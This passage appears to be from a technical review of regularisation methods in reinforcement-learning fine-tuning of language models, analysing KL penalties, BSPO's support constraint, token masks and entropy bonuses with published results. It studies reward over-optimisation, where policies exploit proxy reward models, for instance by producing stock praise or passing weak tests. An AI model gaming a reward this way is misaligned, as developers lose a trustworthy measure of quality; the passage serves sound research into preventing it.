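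Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, measured this effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries with no KL term, with the usual penalty on the policy's divergence from the reference, and with a penalty on the reference's divergence from the policy. The direction affects how strongly the penalty preserves variety. If, for example, the reference uses two correct methods equally often and the policy abandons one, the usual divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, so at β = 0.05 it subtracts at most about 0.03 points from the reward. The reverse divergence is 2.8 nats when the policy still uses the second method once in a thousand attempts, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

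The table gives percentages of problems solved. Bird is the test set for the training task, and Spider is a different set of database questions. The last column averages six mathematics tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL term | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
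| DAPO, no KL term | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| KL in the opposite order | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Every form of training increased the share of Bird problems solved in one attempt but reduced the share solved in 16. The usual KL penalty preserved more variety on Bird than no penalty, but did worse on mathematics. Swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty kept mathematics performance at its initial level and led to a smaller decline on Spider.

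However, the runs differed in more than the direction of the divergence. Li and colleagues used the opposite direction only on questions that the initial model had answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts, about a quarter of the data. On those questions, the policy received no reward and learned to reproduce a stored correct answer. On the others, it had no penalty. The runs with the usual KL penalty did not divide the questions this way. Much of the benefit could therefore come from training on stored answers.

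The results with α-divergences, a family between the two directions of KL, help separate the effect of rehearsal from that of direction. The member closest to the usual direction, apparently tested with the same division of questions, averaged 57.9% on mathematics. That is most of the way from 48.5% to 61.0%, which suggests that rehearsal mattered more than direction there. On Spider, the same divergence scored 80.1%, no better than the usual penalty, so direction seems to matter more on that test.

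The loss of variety also depends on the model. Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model on mathematics and measured its average score on seven mathematics tests, allowing many attempts at each problem. The score fell from 55.1% to 51.8% without a KL term and to 49.6% with the usual one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 65.4% to about 68% with or without the usual term, and to 70.4% when the two distributions in the term were swapped.

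### From checked answers to learned rewards

The evidence on variety probably also applies to learned reward models, because distribution collapse can occur whether a program or a reward model supplies the score. The reversed divergence is a less suitable remedy for them, because it hardly restrains unusual responses. An unusual response that passes a reliable checker is a new solution, but a learned reward model may overrate unusual responses.

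The success of training at β = 0 is also weaker evidence for dropping the penalty with learned rewards, because it depends on how reliable the reward stays as the policy changes. Even automatic checks vary in how reliable they are. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as leaking the answer. After repairs, the trained model's score on a lighter version of the benchmark rose from 59.8% to 65.6%, which supports repairing the reward.

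*GLM-5* is more cautious about learned rewards than about rewards from checked answers. For general conversation, it combines fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write evaluations, because it considers the scoring models more open to exploitation. It also gives the policy human-written responses as examples of style.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that developers using a learned reward could still replace the penalty with early stopping, but they would need to know when to stop. Ivison and colleagues could choose their best checkpoint with a separate set of automatically scored tasks. With a learned reward model, developers need human ratings or a better reward model to make that choice.

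## Whether unsupported tokens mark the limit of a reward model's reliability

In the five-token example, the reward model's one error fell outside the reference nucleus because the example was designed that way. A support constraint only helps if real errors also fall outside its boundary. The most direct evidence comes from Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), an RLHF method that bases its boundary on the responses used to train the reward model. Dai and colleagues, who developed BSPO, measured the reward model's accuracy on each side of that boundary.

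### A reward model that predicts its own training data

BSPO needs the behaviour distribution μ at every token the policy writes. In an ordinary reward model, a scoring layer replaces the one that predicts the next token. Dai and colleagues keep both layers on the same network, which they call ScoreLM, and train it to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

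The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The second term, weighted by α = 0.01, is the next-token prediction loss on the comparison data. A single pass over a response gives both its score and the probability of each token under μ, so the method adds little computation to PPO. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as accurately as standard reward models at all three sizes tested.

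Support measures how well the comparison data cover a phrase, regardless of its quality. The data include rejected responses, so a clumsy phrase that is common among them counts as supported. This is the right result, because the reward model could have learned from those responses that people dislike the phrase.

ScoreLM only approximates μ as defined. It starts as a pretrained language model, so it may give a token a moderate probability because the token was common in pretraining text, even if no response in the comparison data used it in a similar place.

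### The value of an unsupported token

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from a partial response. BSPO leaves the reward model's score alone and changes what the critic learns. For a text s and a next token a, which together make the longer text s′, the update is

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

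where γ is the weight of a reward one step later and Q_min is the lowest value that any token could have. Supported tokens get the standard update. An unsupported token gets the minimum, however highly the reward model would score the finished response. The nucleus penalty subtracts a fixed amount instead, which a large enough overestimate can outweigh.

In practice the critic estimates V, the value of the text so far, and BSPO sets the target for V to −15 immediately after an unsupported token. How strongly this discourages the token depends on another PPO setting, λ. PPO credits each token with the change in V it causes, plus the changes later tokens cause, with each later change multiplied by λ and γ once for every step of delay.

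Suppose γ is 1 and V is 1 everywhere except after an unsupported token. That token lowers V by 16, and the next supported token brings it back up by 16. The unsupported token's credit is −16 if λ is 0, but only −0.8 if λ is 0.95, a common choice. If λ is 1, the two changes cancel and the penalty disappears. Dai and colleagues' list of settings omits λ, so readers can't work out how large the penalty was.

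With a lowest score of −10, they tested minimum values of −10, −15, −20 and −25 and got similar training curves. In the example with λ at 0.95, that range corresponds to penalties from 0.55 to 1.3, which makes the similarity less surprising.

### What the theorems prove

Dai and colleagues prove that repeating the update converges to the same values from any starting point. These values are never higher than the ordinary ones, and unsupported tokens have the lowest value possible. A policy that always picks the highest-value token therefore picks supported tokens. Once a policy uses only supported tokens, its values for those tokens equal the ordinary ones, so the penalty no longer distorts the choice among them. Each further update thus improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

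Improvement here means a higher expected reward under the reward function given to the algorithm. In RLHF that function is the reward model, so the theorems guarantee that the proxy reward rises. Whether the gold reward also rises depends on how accurately the reward model scores supported text, and the proofs make no assumption about that.

The proofs also define an unsupported token as one with zero probability under μ. A softmax layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so under that definition no token would be unsupported and BSPO would reduce to ordinary PPO. The working algorithm therefore uses a threshold of 0.0001 instead of zero.

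This gap matters little for the proofs, which need only a list of at least one permitted token at each position. The list could come from a threshold, a nucleus or a random draw. The threshold does change what support means, because a token with a probability of 0.00005 may well occur in that context in the training data and still count as unsupported, whereas a token with zero probability never occurs there. Since the theorems hold even for a random list, they can't be evidence that this particular list matches the region where the reward model is reliable.

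Two smaller gaps separate the proofs from the algorithm. First, the proofs assume that each update uses exact values to move all the probability at a position to the best token, whereas PPO takes small steps with an approximate critic. Taken literally, the proofs' optimal policy gives one response per prompt, which is distribution collapse. Second, the guarantee begins only once the policy avoids unsupported tokens, and the update that first removes them can lower the proxy reward.

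### Gold reward and unsupported tokens

The experiments follow the synthetic design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Dai and colleagues trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They then used the gold model to relabel 30,000 examples and trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on them. The policy started as Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model.

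The experiments compared BSPO with five baselines. Three were PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, and Constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near a target. The other two used ensembles of four reward models, one subtracting the variance of the scores and the other taking the lowest score. The proxy reward rose under every method, but most baselines over-optimised. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and reached the highest level.

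In the baseline runs, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose steeply as over-optimisation began, while under BSPO it stayed low. The sampling settings probably raised these counts, because the policy sampled at a temperature of 1.2 with no nucleus cut-off. That temperature makes a one-in-10,000 token about 4.6 times as likely relative to a nearly certain one. Ordinary sampling would produce fewer unsupported tokens, so penalising them would have less effect.

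To test whether unsupported tokens mark the limit of the proxy's reliability, Dai and colleagues collected responses from three runs of PPO without a penalty that differed only in random seed. They paired each response with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same one higher. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained any unsupported token.

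| PPO run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.9% | 58.1% | 17.8 |
| Second | 71.6% | 62.3% | 9.3 |
| Third | 74.8% | 59.0% | 15.8 |

The proxy's accuracy on supported responses was close to its accuracy on held-out comparisons. On unsupported responses, it was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's main text reports only the first run, which has the largest gap, but accuracy was lower on unsupported responses in all three runs.

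### Length and timing as rival explanations

The gap shows that unsupported tokens and wrong judgements tend to occur in the same responses. Something else that accompanies unsupported tokens, such as response length, could cause the errors and produce the same gap.

Response length alone can make the proxy less accurate on responses that contain unsupported tokens. Suppose each token has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, so that 39% of 100-token responses and 78% of 300-token responses contain at least one. Suppose also that the two lengths are equally common, and that the proxy's accuracy is 76% on the short responses and 56% on the long ones, regardless of which tokens they contain. Its accuracy is then 71% on responses without unsupported tokens and 63% on the rest. This hypothetical 8-point gap is nearly as large as the smallest gap in the table and a little under half of the largest.

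Both assumptions are plausible. Dai and colleagues report that responses from unpenalised PPO grew towards the maximum length, and the accuracy figures come from that kind of run. Reward models are also prone to errors about length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a standard Bradley–Terry reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. A redesigned reward model reduced this to 0.123, so most of the correlation was avoidable.

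Timing could have the same effect. Unsupported responses became more frequent as training went on, so many of them come from late in the run, when the policy has had the most time to exploit the proxy. By then the proxy may score the policy's response above the initial model's in almost every pair. If the gold model also scores the policy's response higher in 58% of those pairs, the proxy's accuracy on them is 58%, regardless of which tokens the responses contain.

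Accuracy is also a coarse measure of the errors that over-optimisation requires, which are large overestimates of a response's quality. It gives a pair of nearly equal responses the same weight as a pair in which the proxy is badly wrong, and it does not distinguish overrating a response from underrating it.

A better test would compare supported and unsupported responses of the same length from the same stage of training. Researchers could also replace an unsupported token with a supported synonym and see whether the proxy's error shrinks. If it doesn't, the token merely accompanied some other fault in the response.

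The BSPO runs are stronger evidence than the accuracy gap, because they intervened on unsupported tokens and the gold reward improved. But the intervention also affected length. BSPO's responses stayed moderate in length without explicit length control, perhaps because each extra token is another chance to incur the penalty. Length is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since the KL penalty and the lowest-score ensemble also kept responses short but reached lower gold rewards. However, they may have made responses too short. Running PPO with a tuned length penalty would help separate the effect of length from that of penalizing unsupported tokens.

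Best-of-n sampling gives another reason to doubt that rare tokens are the main source of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimisation there too, although every sample comes from the reference policy. This isn't decisive, because with a very large n, the selected samples can contain rare tokens, but it suggests that reward models mis-score some fairly ordinary text.

### Was a KL penalty part of BSPO?

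Dai and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL divergence for BSPO and for KL penalties with several coefficients. The KL-penalised runs over-optimised at fairly small divergences, while BSPO's gold reward held up at larger ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same curve at every KL coefficient, as if only the distance mattered. BSPO's separate curve suggests that the tokens the policy moves towards also matter. This is the best evidence for Dai and colleagues' complaint that KL divergence ignores where the reward model is reliable.

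The result that counts is the higher gold reward, because a large divergence is no achievement in itself.

It is unclear whether the BSPO runs also used a KL penalty. The published pseudo-code includes one, with a coefficient ν. A footnote states that the two kinds of regularisation are compatible and that the comparison with the KL-only method was fair, but the list of settings gives no value for ν. The experiments compare a support constraint with a KL penalty if ν was zero, but show what a support constraint adds to a KL penalty if ν was positive. The latter is a weaker claim, though perhaps more useful to a developer who already uses a KL penalty.

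Thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ all prevented over-optimisation, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement. Dai and colleagues suggest that the high threshold rejects good tokens and the low one lets bad tokens through. The explanation for the high threshold makes sense. But if the low threshold let bad tokens through, we would expect the gold reward to rise and then fall, as it did under PPO, rather than improve more slowly.

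The threshold's hundredfold working range is still convenient, and wider than the range of β a developer can usually rely on. But later users have continued to tune it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses BSPO as a baseline, tries the same three working values and keeps the best one for each dataset.

### Tests beyond the gold model

In one experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original UltraFeedback preferences, used it to train policies with three methods, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The initial model's rating was 1178.

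| Method | Elo at step 79 | Elo at step 158 | Wins against the initial model at step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 1182 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 1202 | 1195 | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 61.5% |

Most of the published win rates are whole or half multiples of 1/252, so the test probably used 252 prompts, which would give each rate a standard error of about 3 points. With an error that size, BSPO's lead over the initial model is far too large to plausibly be chance. PPO's decline, which the paper calls severe, could be chance, because its win rate against the initial model fell by only 4 points between the two checkpoints.

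The test shows that BSPO beats unpenalised PPO and one kind of ensemble when scored by a judge that did not label the training data. It had no KL baseline, so it did not compare BSPO with the constraint that most developers would otherwise use.

Other variations used the same gold model. BSPO still did best when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong. On AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset with 20,000 comparisons, PPO and the lowest-score ensemble over-optimised earlier than before, while BSPO again kept improving.

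In an independent experiment by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, the support constraint's highest gold reward was below that of PPO with no constraint. Their policy and proxy were much smaller than Dai and colleagues', and their table records only the peak, so it does not show whether the constraint prevents a later fall. But Dai and colleagues also claim a higher peak, which this experiment did not reproduce. No published study appears to have repeated the measurement of accuracy on supported and unsupported responses.

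### Errors on supported text

Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Human preferences vary more than a gold model's scores. The paper does not extend BSPO to several reward models at once. BSPO also assumes a well-trained reward model. If the reward model learned a wrong preference from its data, such as favoring longer responses, the resulting errors occur on supported text, and the constraint does not prevent them.

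They also mention unfamiliar prompts, for which perhaps no response resembles the reward model's training data. This may be the most serious limit in practice. Support depends on the text so far, and μ comes from a language model that can continue almost any text. Given a question about Norwegian tax law, ScoreLM will assign substantial probability to many next tokens even if no comparison covered the subject. The policy could then write an answer entirely in supported tokens, even though the reward model has no basis for scoring that answer.

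Repetition raises the same difficulty. Once a text has repeated a sentence three times, a language model usually gives the fourth repetition a high probability, so every token of a degenerate text after the first few lines can be supported. A constraint on the response as a whole, such as the one in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, might catch these cases.

### Reward data and the reference nucleus

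BSPO's boundary can differ from the reference nucleus when other models wrote the reward model's training responses. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, some much stronger than Alpaca-7B.

The table gives two invented cases. In the first, the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?". The reference policy nearly always answers with the number alone, but the comparison data contain many worked solutions that begin with "First". In the second, the prompt asks about today's weather. Developers have fine-tuned the reference policy to start with a search request, which opens with a brace, but they reuse an older reward model whose data contain no such requests.

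| Prompt | First token | Reference | μ | In the nucleus (p = 0.9) | Supported (threshold 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "408" | 92% | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic | "First" | 1% | 30% | No | Yes |
| Weather | "{" | 95% | 0.001% | Yes | No |
| Weather | "I" | 4% | 60% | No | Yes |

In the arithmetic case, the nucleus penalty would stop the policy from learning to show its work, even though the reward model was trained on many worked solutions. In the weather case, it would permit search requests, which were absent from the reward model's training data and could get badly wrong scores. BSPO would allow the worked solution but steer the policy away from searching. This would protect the policy from wrong scores, but it would also suppress a skill that the developers had deliberately taught it.

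If the only goal is to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, the reward model's training data are a better basis for the boundary than the reference policy. The reference policy is a reasonable substitute when it, or a closely related model, wrote the responses that people compared. This was usual in early RLHF, but it no longer holds when a developer downloads a reward model or keeps an old one through several generations of policy.

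The cut-offs differ even when the two distributions are identical. A nucleus at p = 0.9 can exclude a token with a probability of nearly 10%, while BSPO's threshold admits anything above 0.01%. BSPO improved more slowly with a threshold of 0.1%, so its good results at 0.01% are poor evidence for a nucleus that is often far stricter. A nucleus with p very close to 1 would be closer to what Dai and colleagues tested.

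## What restricting tokens does to learning

BSPO steers the policy away from unsupported tokens because the reward model may misjudge them. Restricting tokens also changes how the policy learns, even when every score is correct. Reinforcement learning finds better responses by trial and error, and most of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are poor choices at any given position. Excluding tokens could speed up learning, but it could also remove the one token that leads to a better response. The evidence on these effects comes mostly from hard masks rather than soft penalties.

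### A mask copied from the policy

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, suspected that the size of the vocabulary made training unstable. Their method, NLPO, keeps a second copy of the policy and refreshes it only every few updates. At each position, the policy may sample only tokens in the copy's top-p nucleus. Otherwise NLPO is PPO with a KL penalty, and a controller adjusts the penalty's coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target.

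They trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue film reviews as positively as possible. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 from a classifier trained on labelled reviews. They also measured perplexity, a rough measure of fluency that is lower when a text is more predictable to GPT-2. Before this training, the model had a sentiment score of 0.489 and a perplexity of 32.2. The table gives averages over five runs.

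| KL target | Sentiment, PPO | Sentiment, NLPO | Perplexity, PPO | Perplexity, NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 32.9 | 32.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.578 | 0.581 | 33.5 | 32.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.591 | 33.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.611 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.579 | 0.637 | 33.2 | 32.7 |

NLPO's best sentiment score is higher than PPO's, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the last row. At the other four targets the two methods differ by at most 0.006, which is less than the variation between runs. NLPO is also slightly more fluent at every target.

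These runs used p = 0.9. Stricter masks did worse, with sentiment scores of 0.619 at p = 0.7, 0.588 at both 0.5 and 0.3, and 0.579 at 0.1. At p = 0.1, the mask leaves the policy only one token wherever any token has a probability of at least 10%. PPO without a mask scored 0.605 at its best KL target and 0.579 at the target of 1.0, so the strictest masks either slowed learning or failed to help.

The mask works more like PPO's step-size limit than like a reference constraint, because it is computed from the current policy and does not keep that policy near the reference. In the opening section's example, tokens a, b and c have probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the nucleus at p = 0.9 is a and b. If training raises b to 0.92, the next mask contains only b, and the policy can no longer sample a, the reference's most likely token. The mask can also widen. The policy can't sample c here,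 but it uses the same parameters in every context, so training on other contexts may raise c's probability. If the three probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the next mask will include c.

Ramamurthy and colleagues consider the moving mask an advantage, because a recent copy of the policy is better adapted to the task than the initial model is. The sentiment score varied somewhat with how often the mask was refreshed. It was 0.594 with a refresh at every update, 0.637 with one every 20 updates and 0.603 with one every 50.

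They also warn that a mask from a model with no knowledge of the task will remove the wrong tokens. In two other tasks, writing a sentence from a list of words and describing part of a table, policies that started from the pretrained model learned to repeat their input. Fine-tuning on examples first largely prevented this.

### Four permitted tokens

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply a much tighter mask in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*. Their method, RLPT, permits only the K most probable tokens at each position, and K is usually 4.

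To check that restricting tokens would not rule out good answers, they ranked each token in correct solutions by its probability under the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). With Qwen3-8B, 95.3% of the tokens in human-labelled mathematics solutions were among the four most probable, and 99.2% were in the top 32. In correct solutions that the model wrote itself, 99.9% were in the top four and all were in the top eight.

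The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's own solutions consist of tokens that it finds likely, and the analysis covers only problems that it already solves. The labelled solutions are a better test, and 4.7% of their tokens were excluded. Many of these may be harmless differences in wording. Pang and colleagues found that most excluded tokens were unusual symbols or came at the start of an answer, but they acknowledge that a few could matter in harder problems.

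The algorithm ranks tokens with the version of the policy that generates the responses, although the paper describes the permitted tokens as the base model's choice. That version is the base model only at the start of training, so the mask can drift as NLPO's does. The method also keeps an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

The training program applies the mask twice. During sampling, it rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to 1. It stores the mask and, during the update, sets the scores of excluded tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The ratio in PPO or GRPO then compares two distributions over the same permitted tokens. Many training programs, however, sample from a truncated distribution and compute the update over the full vocabulary, so they train a different distribution from the one they sampled from.

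Pang and colleagues argue that the mask makes updates less noisy. Suppose the sampled token has advantage A, which measures how much better the response was than expected. The gradient for the score of token i is A(1 − π_i) if the policy drew that token and −Aπ_i otherwise. If A is fixed, the total variance over all tokens is

$$A^2\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i) \;=\; A^2\Big(1-\sum_i \pi_i^2\Big)$$

For tokens a, b and c, the total variance is 0.434A². If the mask removes c, the probabilities of a and b become 0.731 and 0.269, and the total variance falls to 0.393A². The published proof assumes that rescaling hardly changes the probabilities, but the total falls even without that assumption, because removing the least likely tokens always concentrates the distribution.

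How much the variance falls depends on how much probability the mask removes. If the excluded tokens have a total probability of 0.1%, the variance falls by at most about 0.002A². The evidence that a mask is safe therefore also suggests that it removes little noise. However, failed responses may contain more rare tokens, and in practice the gradients were smaller and had fewer spikes with the mask.

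Rare tokens may be more disruptive than their frequency suggests because of the small numerical differences between the generating and training programs, which the terminal and GLM-5 recipes had to handle. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the two programs' scores for each token differ by at most ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token at 99% and almost 0.02 for a very rare one. The errors are also biased, because the generating program is more likely to draw a token when numerical error raises that token's probability.

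Their mask is far looser than RLPT's. It keeps every token that is at least 0.0000023 times as probable as the most likely one. When the most likely token has a probability of 50%, the mask keeps any token above about one in a million. They report stable training on mathematics with this cut-off. The theory doesn't explain why the cut-off should be so low, since a token at 10% already has a limit of 0.018. But the result suggests that stability may not require excluding any token useful for learning.

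### Gains in mathematics, code and telecoms

The main RLPT experiments trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps with GRPO and DAPO, with and without the mask. The table gives percentages of correct answers. Math-17k is a set of mathematics problems, and AIME is an American school competition.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with mask | DAPO | DAPO with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-17k | 25.2 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 39.7 |
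| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Programming | 40.9 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 39.0 |
| Telecoms, data networks | 55.7 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| Telecoms, wireless | 50.9 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 49.6 | 50.4 |

The mask's clearest gains were on Math-17k, where it added 3.6 points with GRPO and 3.3 with DAPO. On both AIME tests and in programming, it helped with one algorithm and hurt with the other. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem equals 3.3 points, and in programming no training method improved on the initial model by more than a few hundredths of a point. Pang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model only on Math-17k, where the mask's gain over GRPO was 1.3 points.

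On Math-17k, K = 4 worked better than 8, 16 or 32, and at 32 performance fell back towards that of ordinary GRPO. This supports the idea that a tight mask speeds up learning at first, but 200 steps are too few to show whether it limits what the policy can eventually learn.

### An entropy bonus inside the nucleus

A restriction can also apply to an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, without changing how tokens are sampled. An ordinary entropy bonus covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose two sensible tokens each have a probability of 50%. Moving a tenth of the total probability evenly onto 100,000 irrelevant tokens triples the entropy, from 0.69 to 2.10 nats. If entropy is measured only within the nucleus at p = 0.9, it stays at 0.69, and the policy gains no extra bonus from the change.

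In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a method called SIREN on this idea. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with checkable answers and no KL penalty. An ordinary entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 turned the model's text into nonsense within 40 steps, while a coefficient of 0.001 was safe but barely helped.

SIREN measures entropy within the policy's own nucleus, and only at the positions where entropy is highest, such as the start of a reasoning step. It also replaces the entropy bonus with an anchor, a penalty on the squared difference between this entropy and its value at the start of training. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests, first for the most common of 8 or 32 answers and then for single answers.

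| Version | Most common answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| Anchor alone | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| Anchor and selected positions | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| Anchor and nucleus | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| All three | 54.6 | 46.1 |

The full method did best, but adding the nucleus to the anchor lowered the score for the most common answer unless the method also selected positions. All the scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the test problems.

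Without the anchor, the nucleus did not prevent runaway entropy. Even at a coefficient of 0.0001, entropy rose too far and the single-answer score fell to 30.6. This may be because the nucleus is taken from the policy itself, so it can grow as the policy becomes less certain. A nucleus taken from a frozen reference could not grow at a given position, although the policy could still generate text that leads to contexts where the reference is uncertain.

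### Tokens the policy needs to change

The opposing evidence comes from a task where a few tokens determine success. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out each step. They then trained it on longer numbers with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

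The method of addition stays the same, but the model must now copy more digits than it has before. It often stops one digit early, for example by closing a bracket where it should write a comma. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens at such positions critical tokens. A mistake there almost always makes the final answer wrong, and the pretrained model's predictions are much less certain there than elsewhere.

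An ordinary KL penalty resists changes at these positions as much as at any other. They therefore multiplied the penalty on each token by a power of the reference model's certainty J:

$$J^{m}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad J = 1-\frac{\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\mathcal{H}_{\max}}$$

Here 𝓗_max is the largest possible entropy. In the main experiment m was 150, so the penalty kept 86% of its strength where J was 0.999, 22% where J was 0.99, and almost none where J was 0.9.

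The researchers took a model pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits and trained it on eight-digit numbers. Accuracy rose considerably more with the weighted penalty than with the ordinary one. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its initial level. But performance dropped sharply when m was set to 10,000, which removed the penalty almost everywhere.

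The ordinary penalty was unusually strong in this comparison, with a coefficient β of 5 and a maximum reward of 1. If the right token starts with a probability of 50% and always leads to a correct answer, while the alternative never does, the optimal policy raises that probability to only 55% at β = 5, but to almost 100% at β = 0.05. A smaller coefficient might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the comparison used only one value.

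The effect of a nucleus rule would depend on how unlikely the right token is under the reference. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, the comma and the closing bracket, and the comma is right.

| Reference probability of the comma | Nucleus at p = 0.9 | Threshold of 0.0001 | KL divergence if the policy always writes it | Commas in the first 1,000 responses without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
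| 50% | Permitted | Permitted | 0.7 nats | 500 |
| 3% | Excluded | Permitted | 3.5 nats | 30 |
| 0.001% | Excluded | Excluded | 11.5 nats | 0.01 |

In the first case the nucleus rule works well because it lets the policy choose the comma every time. The eight-digit task probably contains many such cases, since the model already solved 48.8% of additions with two eight-digit numbers before reinforcement learning. That average could also include problems where the model is confidently wrong, and the nucleus would block the correction on those. The same model solved no additions with nine-digit numbers.

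A nucleus harms learning most in the 3% case. Without a mask, the policy would write the comma about 30 times in 1,000 responses and could soon learn from the rewards. A hard mask prevents this. With a soft penalty, the policy would still sample the comma, but any penalty above 1 would outweigh the reward for a correct answer. At 0.001%, a mask does little harm because the policy would hardly ever write the comma anyway.

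RLPT's rule would do better than a nucleus here because the four most probable tokens always include the second most likely one, however confident the model is. The weighted KL penalty has the same weakness as the nucleus, since it gives the policy freedom only where the reference is uncertain. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address overconfidence.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives further evidence for protecting tokens in the middle range. It found that training gradually eliminates rare tokens that start new lines of reasoning. On average, these useful tokens were more probable than irrelevant low-probability tokens, so the paper's method discards the rarest tokens as noise and protects the rest. This raised accuracy by 2.66 percentage points and kept training productive for about 3,000 steps.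 These results favour a low threshold over a nucleus at p = 0.9.

### Results with learned rewards

Most of these experiments used answers that a program could check, so they show how a restriction affects learning but not whether it prevents over-optimisation. The exceptions are NLPO's sentiment task, where a classifier provided the reward, and RLPT's telecoms tasks, where the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. Neither the classifier nor DeepSeek-V3 is a reward model trained on human comparisons, but a policy can exploit the mistakes of either.

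Without a KL penalty, NLPO's mask did not prevent over-optimisation. The sentiment score rose to 0.859 with the mask and 0.847 without it, while perplexity rose to 37.6 and 40.7. Both policies produced stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Human raters scored the text from 1 to 5:

| Method | Positivity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 3.10 | 3.60 |
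| PPO with KL penalty | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 4.41 | 3.16 |

The classifier correctly scored the text as more positive, but it did not measure coherence. Removing the KL penalty lowered coherence by about 0.3 points with or without the mask. A nucleus from the frozen initial model might have done better, since it could not have shifted toward praise during training. But "recommend" is a likely word after "I highly", so it would probably still permit most of each stock phrase.

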